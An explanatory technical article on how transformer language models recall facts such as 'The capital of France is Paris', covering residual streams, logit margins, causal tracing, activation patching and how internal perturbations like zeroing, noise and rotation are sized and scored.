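# Fragility of factual recall in fine-tuned language models under small internal perturbations

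## Language models, stored facts and internal perturbations

A language model is a computer program that predicts the next word of a text. Given the words "The capital of France is", a good model assigns a high probability to "Paris", using only numbers fixed during its training. Factual recall is fragile when a model answers a prompt correctly but gives a different answer after a slight change to the values it computes while processing the same prompt. Researchers make such changes to find out which parts of a model an answer depends on. Similar changes, usually much smaller, also occur by accident because computer hardware rounds numbers.

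Most models in public use have been fine-tuned, which means they were trained further to turn a text predictor into an assistant. Whether fine-tuning makes recalled facts more or less stable is an open question with little direct evidence. Jeong (2026), in *Model Medicine*, tested three models before and after fine-tuning, using only the prompt "The capital of France is". This section uses the same prompt to explain how a model arrives at an answer.

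### From a prompt to a prediction

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. Strictly, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Common English words are mostly single tokens, so the running example is typically five tokens long. Text in other languages breaks into smaller pieces. The German title of one of Einstein's papers, for example, has 12 words and 27 tokens. A model produces its output one token at a time, adding each to the text before it predicts the next. If the answer to a question is "Charles Darwin", the model first has to rank "Charles" highest and then, with "Charles" in place, "Darwin". A test of only the next token therefore covers just the start of an answer.

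Language models learn facts as a by-product of learning to predict text. During pretraining, developers run the model over billions of words and repeatedly adjust its weights, the numbers that define the network, to make the actual next word more probable. Training on "The author of *A Room of One's Own* is Virginia Woolf" shifts the weights toward linking the title with the name. A "stored fact" is shorthand for weights that produce such a link, since the model contains no table of facts.

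Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network built from a stack of similar layers, usually 12 to 96 or more according to a 2025 draft of Jurafsky and Martin's chapter on the transformer. The network first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length stays the same from layer to layer (512 in the original 2017 transformer, and several times that in recent models). The vectors that the model computes internally while processing a prompt are called activations.

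The running vector at each token position has a name of its own, the residual stream. The term and the way of thinking behind it come from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Every layer contains two blocks, and each takes the stream as its input and adds its output back in:

- The attention block combines information from the current position and earlier ones. It computes a weight for each of those positions, takes a weighted sum of what they hold, and adds the result to the stream at the current position.
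- The MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron", also called the feed-forward block) handles each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix.

Here, a component is one attention block or one MLP block in a given layer. Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model that Jeong tested, has 26 layers and so 52 components. In the example, the model predicts the word after "is" from the residual stream at the position of "is". The answer depends on "France", one position earlier, and only attention can carry information from there to "is".

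Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the two steps in layer $l$ at position $i$ as

$$x_i^{\text{mid},l} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(x_1^{l-1}, \dots, x_i^{l-1})$$

$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid},l} + \text{MLP}^l(x_i^{\text{mid},l})$$

where $x$ is the residual stream. Both steps are additions, and neither overwrites what was there before. If somebody alters the stream in layer 5, the alteration remains in it through layer 26 unless a later component happens to add something that cancels it. Every later component also computes its own output from the altered stream. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes the stream as the only channel through which components communicate across layers, which is why it is such a convenient place to intervene.

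### Logits, margins and flips

At the top of the stack, the model multiplies the final stream at the last position by one more matrix, the unembedding matrix $W_U$. The result is a list with one number for each token in the vocabulary. These raw scores are the logits. Because the final stream is a sum and multiplication by a matrix is linear, the logits are a sum too. At the last position $n$, Ferrando and colleagues split them into a term from the original token vector and one from each component:

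$$\text{logits} = x_n W_U + \sum_l \text{Attn}^l W_U + \sum_l \text{MLP}^l W_U$$

One can then ask how much the MLP block in layer 22, for instance, adds directly to the score of "Paris". The equation simplifies the rescaling that transformers apply to the stream before each block, and usually once more before the unembedding. Because of this rescaling, a change to one component's output slightly changes how much the others contribute.

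To get probabilities, the model applies the softmax function, which raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Jurafsky and Martin work through an example with the prompt "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary cut down to four words. The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Greedy decoding, the simplest way to choose a token, picks the one with the highest probability, here "all".

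Now add 10 to all four logits. Every term in the formula gains the same factor, $e^{10}$, which cancels:

$$\frac{e^{z_i + c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + c}} = \frac{e^c \, e^{z_i}}{e^c \sum_j e^{z_j}} = p_i$$

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between logits matter. A perturbation that lowers the logit of "Paris" by 2 has no effect on the answer if it also lowers every other logit by 2.

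The most important difference is the margin, which is the logit of the leading token minus the logit of the runner-up. In the four-word example it is 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3. The margin is also the logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities, so "all" is $e^{0.3}$, or about 1.35, times as probable as "the". A flip occurs when a different token comes to have the highest logit. If a perturbation lowers the logit of "all" by 0.2 and raises the logit of "the" by 0.2, each change is smaller than the margin, but together they amount to 0.4, and "the" now leads by 1.1 to 1.0. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) sets out the general condition, which is that a flip occurs when another token gains more on the leader than the original gap between the two.

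When the leading token has a low probability, its margin can be small or large. If "Paris" has 20% and the next token 19%, the margin is about 0.05. If the next token has 2% instead, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens, the margin is 2.3. High probabilities are more informative, since a token at 90% must have a margin of at least 2.2 when all its rivals together share the other 10%.

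A flip is not always an error. A model that goes from "Paris" to "Lyon" has lost the fact, at least for that run, but one that goes from "Paris" to a line break or an opening quotation mark may still produce "Paris" a token later. Only a longer output would show whether it does. Flips are also specific to greedy decoding. Chat products more often pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so a small perturbation slightly shifts the odds of each answer without causing a sharp switch. Researchers prefer greedy decoding here largely because it gives each run a single answer.

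### Base models and instruction-tuned models

A base model is a language model that has only been pretrained. It continues the text it is given, so it may well continue an instruction rather than follow it. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, illustrates this with a small model from the Ministral family.

Developers turn a base model into an assistant in stages. In supervised fine-tuning, they still train it to predict the next token, but on instructions paired with good responses. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the later stages, this step teaches format and the beginnings of instruction-following. Preference training comes next. It uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one marked as better by people or another model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use these judgments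 to train a second network, the reward model, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and adjusts the language model's weights directly from the comparisons. Many recent models go through a further round of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations. The label covers quite different training methods. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines models that have had only supervised fine-tuning separately from models that have been through every stage of post-training, and a finding about one group may not hold for the other.

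Instruction-tuned models are also built to take input in a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers that software wraps around a conversation before the model processes it. When a user asks for the capital of France, the model might receive a marker that opens the system's instructions, a sentence telling it to answer concisely and correctly, a marker that opens the user's turn, and then the question. The markers differ between model families. Templates make it hard to compare base and tuned models fairly. The bare words "The capital of France is" are ordinary input for a base model but unusual for a tuned one, and the template the tuned model was trained on may be largely unfamiliar input for the base model.

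Base and instruction-tuned models can differ even on this simple prompt. Jeong found that the base version of Gemma-2-2B ranked "a" first, at 20.7%, while the instruction-tuned version ranked "Paris" first, at 20.2%. Many sentences could begin this way and go on to describe the city, such as "the capital of France is a major center of fashion" or "the capital of France is a popular place for a honeymoon". All of them add to the probability of the token "a", while only sentences that name the city immediately add to the probability of "Paris". Tuning on questions and answers favors continuations that give the answer, such as "Paris". Ranking "a" first is therefore weak evidence that a base model has not stored the fact. The model might rank "Paris" first if the prompt were a question followed by "A:", which would make an answer the natural continuation. The other two base models in Jeong's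 study did rank "Paris" first on the original prompt.

### Changing the activations, the prompt or the weights

There are several ways to make a model stop answering "Paris", and they test different things.

An internal perturbation changes a model's activations while the prompt and weights stay fixed. The experimenter alters one or more vectors partway through the computation, for instance by replacing the output of a single MLP block with zeros. Jeong's software does this with temporary hooks, pieces of code that modify activations during one pass through the network. When the model runs again without the hook, it gives its original answer.

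Changing the prompt is a different test from perturbing the model's internals. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which the false sentence "The name of the capital city of France is Beijing" comes just before the model has to complete the same sentence. The paper predicts that a well-trained model will do noticeably worse on this than on the clean prompt, and will fail almost completely after a whole paragraph describing Beijing as the heart of France. But a model that answers "Beijing" here is following the prompt, which is often what users want. The switch is evidence of how the model weighs the prompt against what it has stored, but only weak evidence of how securely the fact is stored.

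Internal perturbations are easy to confuse with prompt changes because both alter the activations. Jurafsky and Martin note that prompting changes only the context and the activations, not the weights. The differences caused by a new prompt begin at the bottom of the network and reflect different information. An internal perturbation can be applied at a single layer and position, and it can create activations that no ordinary text would produce. A model might therefore answer every paraphrase of a question correctly and still be sensitive to noise in layer 20.

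Changes to a model's weights affect every later prompt until someone reverses them. Instruction tuning is one such change, as *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, stresses when it contrasts tuning with placing examples in a prompt. So is model editing, in which researchers alter selected weights to replace one particular fact. Du and colleagues trace this approach to work by Meng and colleagues in 2022. Compressing a model by storing its weights with fewer digits also changes them. In a study of fragility in tuned models, tuning changes the weights, which produces two models to compare, and the experimenter then perturbs the activations of each.

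### What a small lead can hide

Such studies ask how easily a small internal change alters a recalled fact, and whether instruction tuning makes that easier or harder.

Ordinary accuracy tests record only whether an answer was right, so "Paris" with a margin of 0.05 and "Paris" with a margin of 5 get the same score. The difference can show up once the model is in use, because greedy decoding on real hardware does not always give the same output for the same prompt, though in principle it should. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) shows that the tokens a model produces can depend on how many other users' prompts are in the same batch, since the batch size affects how the numbers are rounded.

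Rounding errors are tiny, and the margin between the two most probable tokens is usually too large for them to reverse. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026), a study of rounding noise in text generation, measured this margin at 18,689 token positions and found a median of 3.12, which makes the top token more than 20 times as probable as the second. But at 8.1% of positions, the margin was 0.25 or less. These positions come from generated text in general, where a small margin may separate two equally good words, so the share of such small margins among factual answers could be higher or lower.

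## How a model recalls a fact

The recall pathway is the set of components and token positions that produce a factual answer, such as "Paris". The literature also calls it a factual recall circuit. Whether a perturbation changes the answer depends partly on where it falls along this pathway and partly on how many other components support the same answer.

Researchers usually break a fact into a subject, a relation and an attribute. In "The capital of France is", the subject is France, the relation is "capital of" and the attribute is Paris. A model typically gets to the attribute in four steps:

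1. Early MLP blocks enrich the stream at the subject's last token with information about the subject.
2. Attention carries the relation to the final position of the prompt.
3. Attention heads at the final position extract the attribute from the enriched subject. Heads are the parallel units inside an attention block, each with its own attention weights and its own output.
4. Late blocks adjust the scores of the attribute and its rivals.

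*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) describes roughly the first three steps as the standard account. The subject's last token matters because it is the only one in the subject that can attend to the whole name. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, splits "Needle" in "The Space Needle" into "Need" and "le", so the enrichment happens at "le".

### Causal tracing

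Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing to find the activations that carry a fact through the network. The method is a form of activation patching, in which a researcher copies an activation from one run of a model into another run to see what it causes. It needs three runs:

- In the clean run, the model processes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the software saves every activation. The expected answer is "Seattle".
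- In the corrupted run, the software adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer. The model loses information about the subject and will probably give a wrong answer.
- In the restored run, the model starts from the noisy vectors again, but the software overwrites one activation with its value from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

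If the overwritten activation brings "Seattle" back, it carries information that the answer depends on. The indirect effect measures how much of the answer's probability returns. For a correct answer $o$ and an activation $h_i^{(l)}$ at position $i$ in layer $l$, it is

$$\text{IE} = P_{*,\ \text{clean}\ h_i^{(l)}}[o] - P_*[o]$$

where the asterisk marks the corrupted run. The total effect, $\text{TE} = P[o] - P_*[o]$, is everything the noise took away. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, give an example in which GPT-J assigned "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run, a total effect of 0.922. An activation that brought the probability back to 0.5 would have an indirect effect of 0.499.

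Meng and colleagues ran the procedure on 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. This model has 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights. The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single activation, in layer 15 at the subject's last token, raised that probability by 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly half of the loss. Restoring activations near the top of the network at the final position also had large effects, as expected, because the model computes its prediction from them.

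They then tested the MLP and attention blocks separately. Restoring the output of a single block did almost nothing, so they restored about ten adjacent layers at a time. At the subject's last token, the MLP blocks had a peak effect of 6.6 points and the attention blocks only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the final position. The need to restore so many layers at once suggests that many blocks each supply a little of the fact.

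A further test kept the MLP outputs at the subject's last token at their corrupted values while restoring activations as before. Restorations in the lowest layers then lost their effect, but those in higher layers kept most of theirs. The clean signal in the low layers therefore helped only if the MLP blocks above could process it. Meng and colleagues proposed that middle-layer MLP blocks take in a representation of the subject and add properties of that subject to the residual stream, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the final position.

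Some facts did not fit this pattern. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", and the headquarters of "Mitsubishi Electric" did not depend on "Electric". Meng and colleagues set the noise at three times the standard deviation of the model's token vectors. When they tried one standard deviation, the total effect became very small, so GPT-2 XL could evidently tolerate considerable noise in its representation of the subject and still recall the fact.

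### From the subject to the final position

Causal tracing locates information but does not track how it moves. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied this movement in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They used about 1,200 prompts each for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, all of which the model completed correctly. For several adjacent layers at a time, they stopped the final position from attending to chosen earlier positions and measured how much the answer's probability dropped.

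Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt, which expresses the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, and the layers where this mattered most came earlier. This order held whether the subject or the relation came first in the sentence. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) later found the same order in four architectures and eight families of prompts, some of them about verb tenses and plurals. The relation began to control the output in the middle layers, and the entity only in late ones.

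Geva and colleagues also examined what the stream at the subject's last token contains before information from it moves to the final position. They multiplied that stream by the unembedding matrix, as if the model were about to predict a word there, and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. In the upper layers, close to half of these tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, the top tokens in GPT-2 XL included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The same vector therefore contained incorrect countries and cities along with the correct ones.

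Most of this enrichment came from the MLP blocks. Setting the outputs of early MLP blocks to zero, ten layers at a time, reduced the share of related tokens by about 88%, while doing the same to attention blocks reduced it by less than 30%. One reason the model stores so much at the subject is that a token can't attend to later ones. In "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model processes the name without access to the later words that indicate which fact is needed.

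The model then selects one attribute at the final position. For 68.2% of the prompts in GPT-2 XL, at least one attention block added an output there that, read on its own, had the model's eventual answer as its top token, compared with 31.3% for MLP blocks. The attribute ranked only about 1,000th on average in the enriched subject vector, so the attention heads were promoting it over many other candidates. Some heads also store facts themselves, and in 30.2% of these extractions, a head's weights directly linked the subject to the attribute. All of these readings apply the unembedding matrix to intermediate vectors, which is only an approximation and is less accurate in early layers.

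The order of these steps limits where a perturbation can disrupt recall. Once the last head has read from "France", changing the activations at that position cannot affect the next token. The same change a few layers earlier could alter everything the heads extract.

### What the late blocks do

In *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) traced prompts like "The capital of France is" through the last layers of language models. Their main experiments used GPT-2 small, whose 12 layers they numbered from 0 to 11, with 15 countries in 15 differently worded prompts.

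Two attention heads, in layers 9 and 10, moved the name of the country to the final position. The country remained more probable than its capital until the MLP block of layer 10 reversed the order. The block's output hardly resembled the vector for either name, but Lv and colleagues split it into two parts, a remainder and a weighted sum of what the heads had added. Within the plane defined by the vectors for country and capital, the remainder pointed almost exactly from the country toward the capital, with a cosine similarity of 0.946 (1 would be a perfect match). For the whole output the similarity was only 0.361, so the conclusion depends heavily on how they split it.

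In this account, an MLP block turns "France" into "Paris" at the final position, whereas Geva and colleagues found that attention usually delivers the attribute itself. The accounts overlap somewhat, since the layer 9 head in GPT-2 small already raised the scores of some capitals, and Geva and colleagues also saw MLP blocks produce the answer in a minority of cases. The roles of attention and MLP blocks probably vary with the model and the fact.

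The last layer of GPT-2 small lowered the probability of the correct answer. Its attention heads added common tokens such as "and" and "a", and its MLP block pushed the residual stream toward an average token. When Lv and colleagues suppressed both effects, the probability of the correct capital rose from 5.53% to 25.93%. They suggest that models learn this behavior because training heavily penalizes confident mistakes. A similar effect could be part of why the base version of Gemma-2-2B ranks "a" above "Paris", although Lv and colleagues tested only GPT-2, OPT and Llama-2 models.

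### Many weak contributions

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, calculated how much each attention head in Pythia-2.8b, an open research model, adds directly to the logit of each candidate, and which words in the prompt each head's contribution came from. They found four sources of support for the right answer:

- Subject heads attend to the subject and raise its attributes, whatever the prompt asks. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one such head still raised "basketball".
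- Relation heads attend to the relation and raise many answers of the right type. On prompts about capitals they raised a range of cities, with almost the same preferences for every country.
- Mixed heads attend to both and do both jobs.
- MLP blocks at the final position raise many answers of the right type without favoring the correct one.

Few of these could produce the answer alone. For "The Colosseum is in the country of", the subject supports "Italy" and "Rome", while the relation supports "Italy" and "Spain". "Italy" ranks first because both support it, but the other candidates rank close behind. For "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", the model's top three tokens were "France", "Belgium" and "Paris".

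The study used only 106 handwritten prompts and did not measure how important each mechanism is, though similar heads appeared in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and other Pythia models. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) also found that separate contributions add up, in prompts where a date determines the correct answer. In four open-weight models, information about the date reached the answer by two parallel routes, one through the subject and one directly to the final position. The balance between the routes varied from question to question.

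Chughtai and colleagues illustrate the principle with a model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One component adds 1 to the score of "true" for every multiple of 2, another adds 1 for every multiple of 3, and a fixed bias of 1.5 favors "false". The number 12 gets 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the model answers "true". The number 8 gets 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so it answers "false". If either component were removed, 12 would also get −0.5 and the model would wrongly answer "false".

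Other sums of weak contributions are much safer. Suppose five components each add 1.0 to the score of "Paris", and the only rival is "Lyon":

| | Support for "Paris" | Support for "Lyon" | Lead of "Paris" | Lead after removing one of the five | Lead after weakening all five by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 5.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Finely balanced | 5.0 | 4.7 | 0.3 | −0.7 | −0.2 |

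The five components are identical in both rows. In the redundant case, the model could lose any three of them and still answer "Paris". In the finely balanced case, losing any one flips the answer, and so does slightly weakening all five. So the size of a component's contribution is a poor guide to whether the answer depends on it, unless one also knows how strong the opposition is. This arithmetic assumes that everything else stays fixed, but in a real model, later components respond to the change and sometimes partly make up for it.

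Both cases have some support in experiments. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) looks for the smallest sets of layers that the subject's representation must pass through for the model to recall an attribute. These sets often skip many layers. Removing any layer from such a set hurts recall, but the paper describes the overall process as redundant. A model might therefore depend on every step of one route and still have another route available.

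Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, found that a memorized answer and a competing one can be fairly closely balanced. They gave Pythia-1.4b a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", then asked for the capital of Poland. Among examples where the model had answered correctly from memory, multiplying part of one attention head's computation by −0.7 switched 86% to the false answer. Making the model return to the memorized answer was harder. However, the false statement in the prompt had already strengthened the false answer, and a factor of −0.7 is not a small change, since it reverses the head's contribution.

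### Differences between model families

Until 2025, most of this evidence came from GPT-style models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 correctly recalled facts for each. The DeepSeek models were Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek had trained further on the output of its larger R1 model.

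Choe and colleagues began with causal tracing at the subject's last token. In GPT and Llama models, restoring the early MLP blocks generally had the largest effect, as in the earlier work. In Qwen models and the DeepSeek models built on them, early attention blocks stood out. They then did a severing test, in which they restored an activation but kept one kind of block at its corrupted values in the layer where its effects were most concentrated. If the block was essential, most of the restored probability should disappear.

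| Model | Early blocks with strong restoration effects | Loss from severing attention | Loss from severing MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | MLP | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | MLP | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Attention | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Attention | −0.1% | 83.6% |

The tests gave conflicting results for the two Qwen-based models. Attention appeared important when it was restored, but severing it had almost no effect. Choe and colleagues suggest that information can take other routes around a severed attention block. They also ran a harsher test, in which they set the outputs of five adjacent layers to zero and counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens were related to the subject. Zeroing early attention substantially reduced that number in both models.

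Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen-based models rely more on attention than on MLP blocks. Given the severing results, it is safer to conclude that early attention plays a larger part in Qwen than in most GPT and Llama models, while MLP blocks matter in all of them. There were also exceptions within families. Early attention contributed strongly in GPT-2 Large, zeroing it did clear damage in Llama-3.2-3B, and a 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model gave inconsistent results. Choe and colleagues considered differences in tokenization and architecture as explanations but could not determine the cause. None of the 17 models belongs to the Gemma family.

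The positions seem to vary less than the blocks. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found the same two sites in every language model it tested. One was in early layers across the subject's tokens, and the other was in middle to late layers at the end of the prompt. Both involved attention and MLP blocks. In such models extended to accept images, only the late site was active, so a model can contain a recall pathway that it doesn't use for a new kind of input.

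Many newer models also replace the single MLP block in a layer with a set of smaller ones, called experts, and activate only a few for each token. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) traced factual recall in two such models. In a Qwen3 model, the strongest effect was in layer 44, where one expert had an effect of its own. In Mixtral, the strongest effect was around layers 19 to 21 and came from the active experts as a group, with no evidence that the single expert selected for testing was special. Zeroing an MLP block can therefore be quite a different intervention from one model to another.

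### Restoring an answer and storing a fact

Causal tracing suggests, but does not prove, that a fact is stored where the tracing effect is largest. Meng and colleagues supported this view by changing the weights of a single MLP block in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, which could make the model give a new answer, such as Paris for the location of the Space Needle.

Hase and colleagues tested the connection fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. Edits did not work best in the layers where a fact had its largest tracing effect, although they should have if tracing finds where a fact is stored. In layer 6, the usual choice for editing this model, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.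 Edits succeeded in almost every layer, but not in the last.

One explanation is the structure of the residual stream. An activation in layer 15 contains the sum of everything that earlier blocks added at that position, so restoring it can bring back an answer that came from layer 5. A successful edit doesn't prove where a fact was stored either. Chughtai and colleagues cite work suggesting that an edit may introduce a "loud" fact, strong enough to override what the model had stored elsewhere. Hase and colleagues still consider tracing a reasonable way to study where information is present during a run.

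*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that restoring an activation tests whether it is sufficient for the answer, while breaking it tests whether it is necessary. In the redundant example with "Paris" and "Lyon", any two of the five components are sufficient, and no single one is necessary. Removing them one at a time would not flip the answer, which might suggest that none of them mattered.

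The results also depend on how the researcher corrupts the prompt. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) repeated causal tracing on GPT-2 XL, corrupting the prompt either with noise or by swapping the subject for a similar one, such as replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum. With noise, they found the familiar peak in the MLP blocks around layer 16. With replacement, the peak barely stood out, and across their tests it was two to five times higher with noise. They suspect that noise puts the model into states that ordinary text never produces, but they do not dismiss the earlier findings.

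The layer where causal tracing locates a fact can change with the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that causal tracing located the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris in layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for a third phrasing. A perturbation to one layer might therefore disrupt recall of a fact under one wording but not another.

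## How internal perturbations are made and scored

Perturbation tests differ in how far they move an activation, and a model that withstands one test may fail another simply because the second change was larger. One way to compare sizes is the relative change. If the original activation is the vector $a$ and the altered one is $a'$, it is

$$r = \frac{\lVert a' - a \rVert}{\lVert a \rVert}$$

where $\lVert a \rVert$ is the length of the vector, also called its norm. A relative change of 0.1 moves the activation by a tenth of its own length.

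| Intervention | New activation | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | zero | 1 |
| Doubling | $2a$ | 1 |
| Mean replacement | the average $\bar{a}$ over many prompts | $\lVert \bar{a} - a \rVert / \lVert a \rVert$ |
| Patching | $b$, from a run on another prompt | $\lVert b - a \rVert / \lVert a \rVert$ |
| Gaussian noise | $a$ plus a random number with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of its $n$ entries | about $\sigma \sqrt{n} / \lVert a \rVert$ |
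| Rotation by an angle $\alpha$ | a vector of the same length in a new direction | $2 \sin(\alpha/2)$ |

### Zeroing, doubling and averaging a component

Jeong perturbed one attention or MLP block at a time by zeroing its output, doubling it or replacing it with its mean. Zeroing and doubling change the output by 100% in opposite directions, so neither is guaranteed to be small. Their effect on the residual stream, to which the block adds its output, depends on the size of that output relative to the stream. Zeroing a block that adds a vector of length 5 to a stream of length 100 changes the stream by 5%, while zeroing one that adds a vector of length 60 changes it by 60%.

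Mean replacement keeps the part of the block's output that is common to all prompts and removes only the part specific to the current prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* calls it slightly more principled than zeroing, because a zero activation has no special meaning in a model. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the reward models used in preference training, warns that zeroing always produces activations outside the normal range. Mean replacement can also be a large change if the block's output on the current prompt is far from its average.

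Some perturbations flipped the instruction-tuned Gemma model, and Jeong describes them as small, citing a logit change of only +0.042. That number measures the effect on a logit, not the size of the change to the activations, which came from zeroing, doubling or averaging an entire block. The two can differ because a block can write a long vector that hardly affects any logit, and later layers can amplify a slight change into a large effect.

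### Patching from another prompt

The second prompt determines the size of a patch and what it changes. To study how a model completes "The Colosseum is in", a researcher could patch in activations from "The Louvre is in" to change only the landmark, or from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" to change only the language.

A researcher can also apply part of a patch by setting the activation to $a + \lambda(b - a)$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the change is a tenth of a full patch. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that unequal ranges of $\lambda$ can distort a comparison. In 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, they compared patching one attention block at a time with patching two together. The single patches used values of $\lambda$ from −0.5 to 1.5, but the joint patches used only $\lambda = 1$. In 105 runs, joint patching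 seemed to provide weaker evidence than single patching about at least one possible mechanism. When both methods used the same range, this happened in only 9 runs.

The effect of a patch also depends on what the rest of the network is doing. Copying an activation from a corrupted run into a clean one ("noising") and copying it the other way ("denoising") test the same component against different backgrounds. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the two results differ by an interaction term, and that this term can be no larger than the product of three quantities:

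- how far the change of prompt moves the component's output
- how far it moves the information that bypasses the component
- how sharply the later computation curves between the runs

The interaction is therefore small when the two prompts are close. When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, noising and denoising ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.996. In another task, the prompt introduced Mary and John and stopped before naming the person John gave a drink to, and the model had to answer "Mary". When the other prompt in the pair used unrelated names, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

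Patching more components can have a smaller effect. On the same task, patching all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small reduced the model's preference for the right name less than patching only the 26 heads in the known circuit for the task.

### Noise scaled to the activation

Gaussian noise has no particular target, which makes it a natural test of general robustness. To get a relative change of $r$, a researcher sets the standard deviation to

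$$\sigma = \frac{r \lVert a \rVert}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Activations in GPT-2 small have 768 entries, and *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) gives a typical length of about 56 near the bottom of the network. A 10% perturbation there would have a length of about 5.6, which requires a $\sigma$ of about 0.20.

Without this scaling, the same $\sigma$ can leave one model unharmed but severely impair another. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, added noise to every attention and MLP output while eight models processed one sentence of a prompt. They then asked easy questions, such as which of two sentences was about animals. Mistral-Small-24B kept at least 95% accuracy only up to a $\sigma$ of 0.004, while Seed-OSS-36B did so up to 0.27, almost 70 times as much.

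The same study also tested dropout, which zeroes each entry of a vector with probability $q$ and divides the remaining entries by $1 - q$. This changes the vector by about $\sqrt{q/(1-q)}$ times its length, however long it is. Measured by this relative change, the most tolerant model withstood less than three times as much dropout as the least tolerant. Much of the 70-fold gap for noise therefore probably comes from differences in the scale of the models' activations rather than in their robustness.

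### Rotation at constant norm

Adding noise also tends to lengthen a vector, so a response could come from the new length or from the new direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, avoid this by rotating the activation:

$$a(\alpha) = \cos\alpha \cdot a + \sin\alpha \cdot \lVert a \rVert \cdot d$$

Here $d$ is a unit vector (a vector of length 1) orthogonal to $a$. To rotate toward a direction that is not orthogonal, they first subtract the part of it that lies along $a$ and rescale the rest. Because $\cos^2\alpha + \sin^2\alpha = 1$, the length stays the same at every angle. The distance moved is

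$$\lVert a(\alpha) - a \rVert = \lVert a \rVert \sqrt{(1 - \cos\alpha)^2 + \sin^2\alpha} = 2 \sin(\alpha/2) \, \lVert a \rVert$$

The relative change is about 0.17 at 10 degrees and 0.52 at 30 degrees. At 60 degrees it is exactly 1, so the activation has moved as far as if it had been set to zero, but its length is unchanged.

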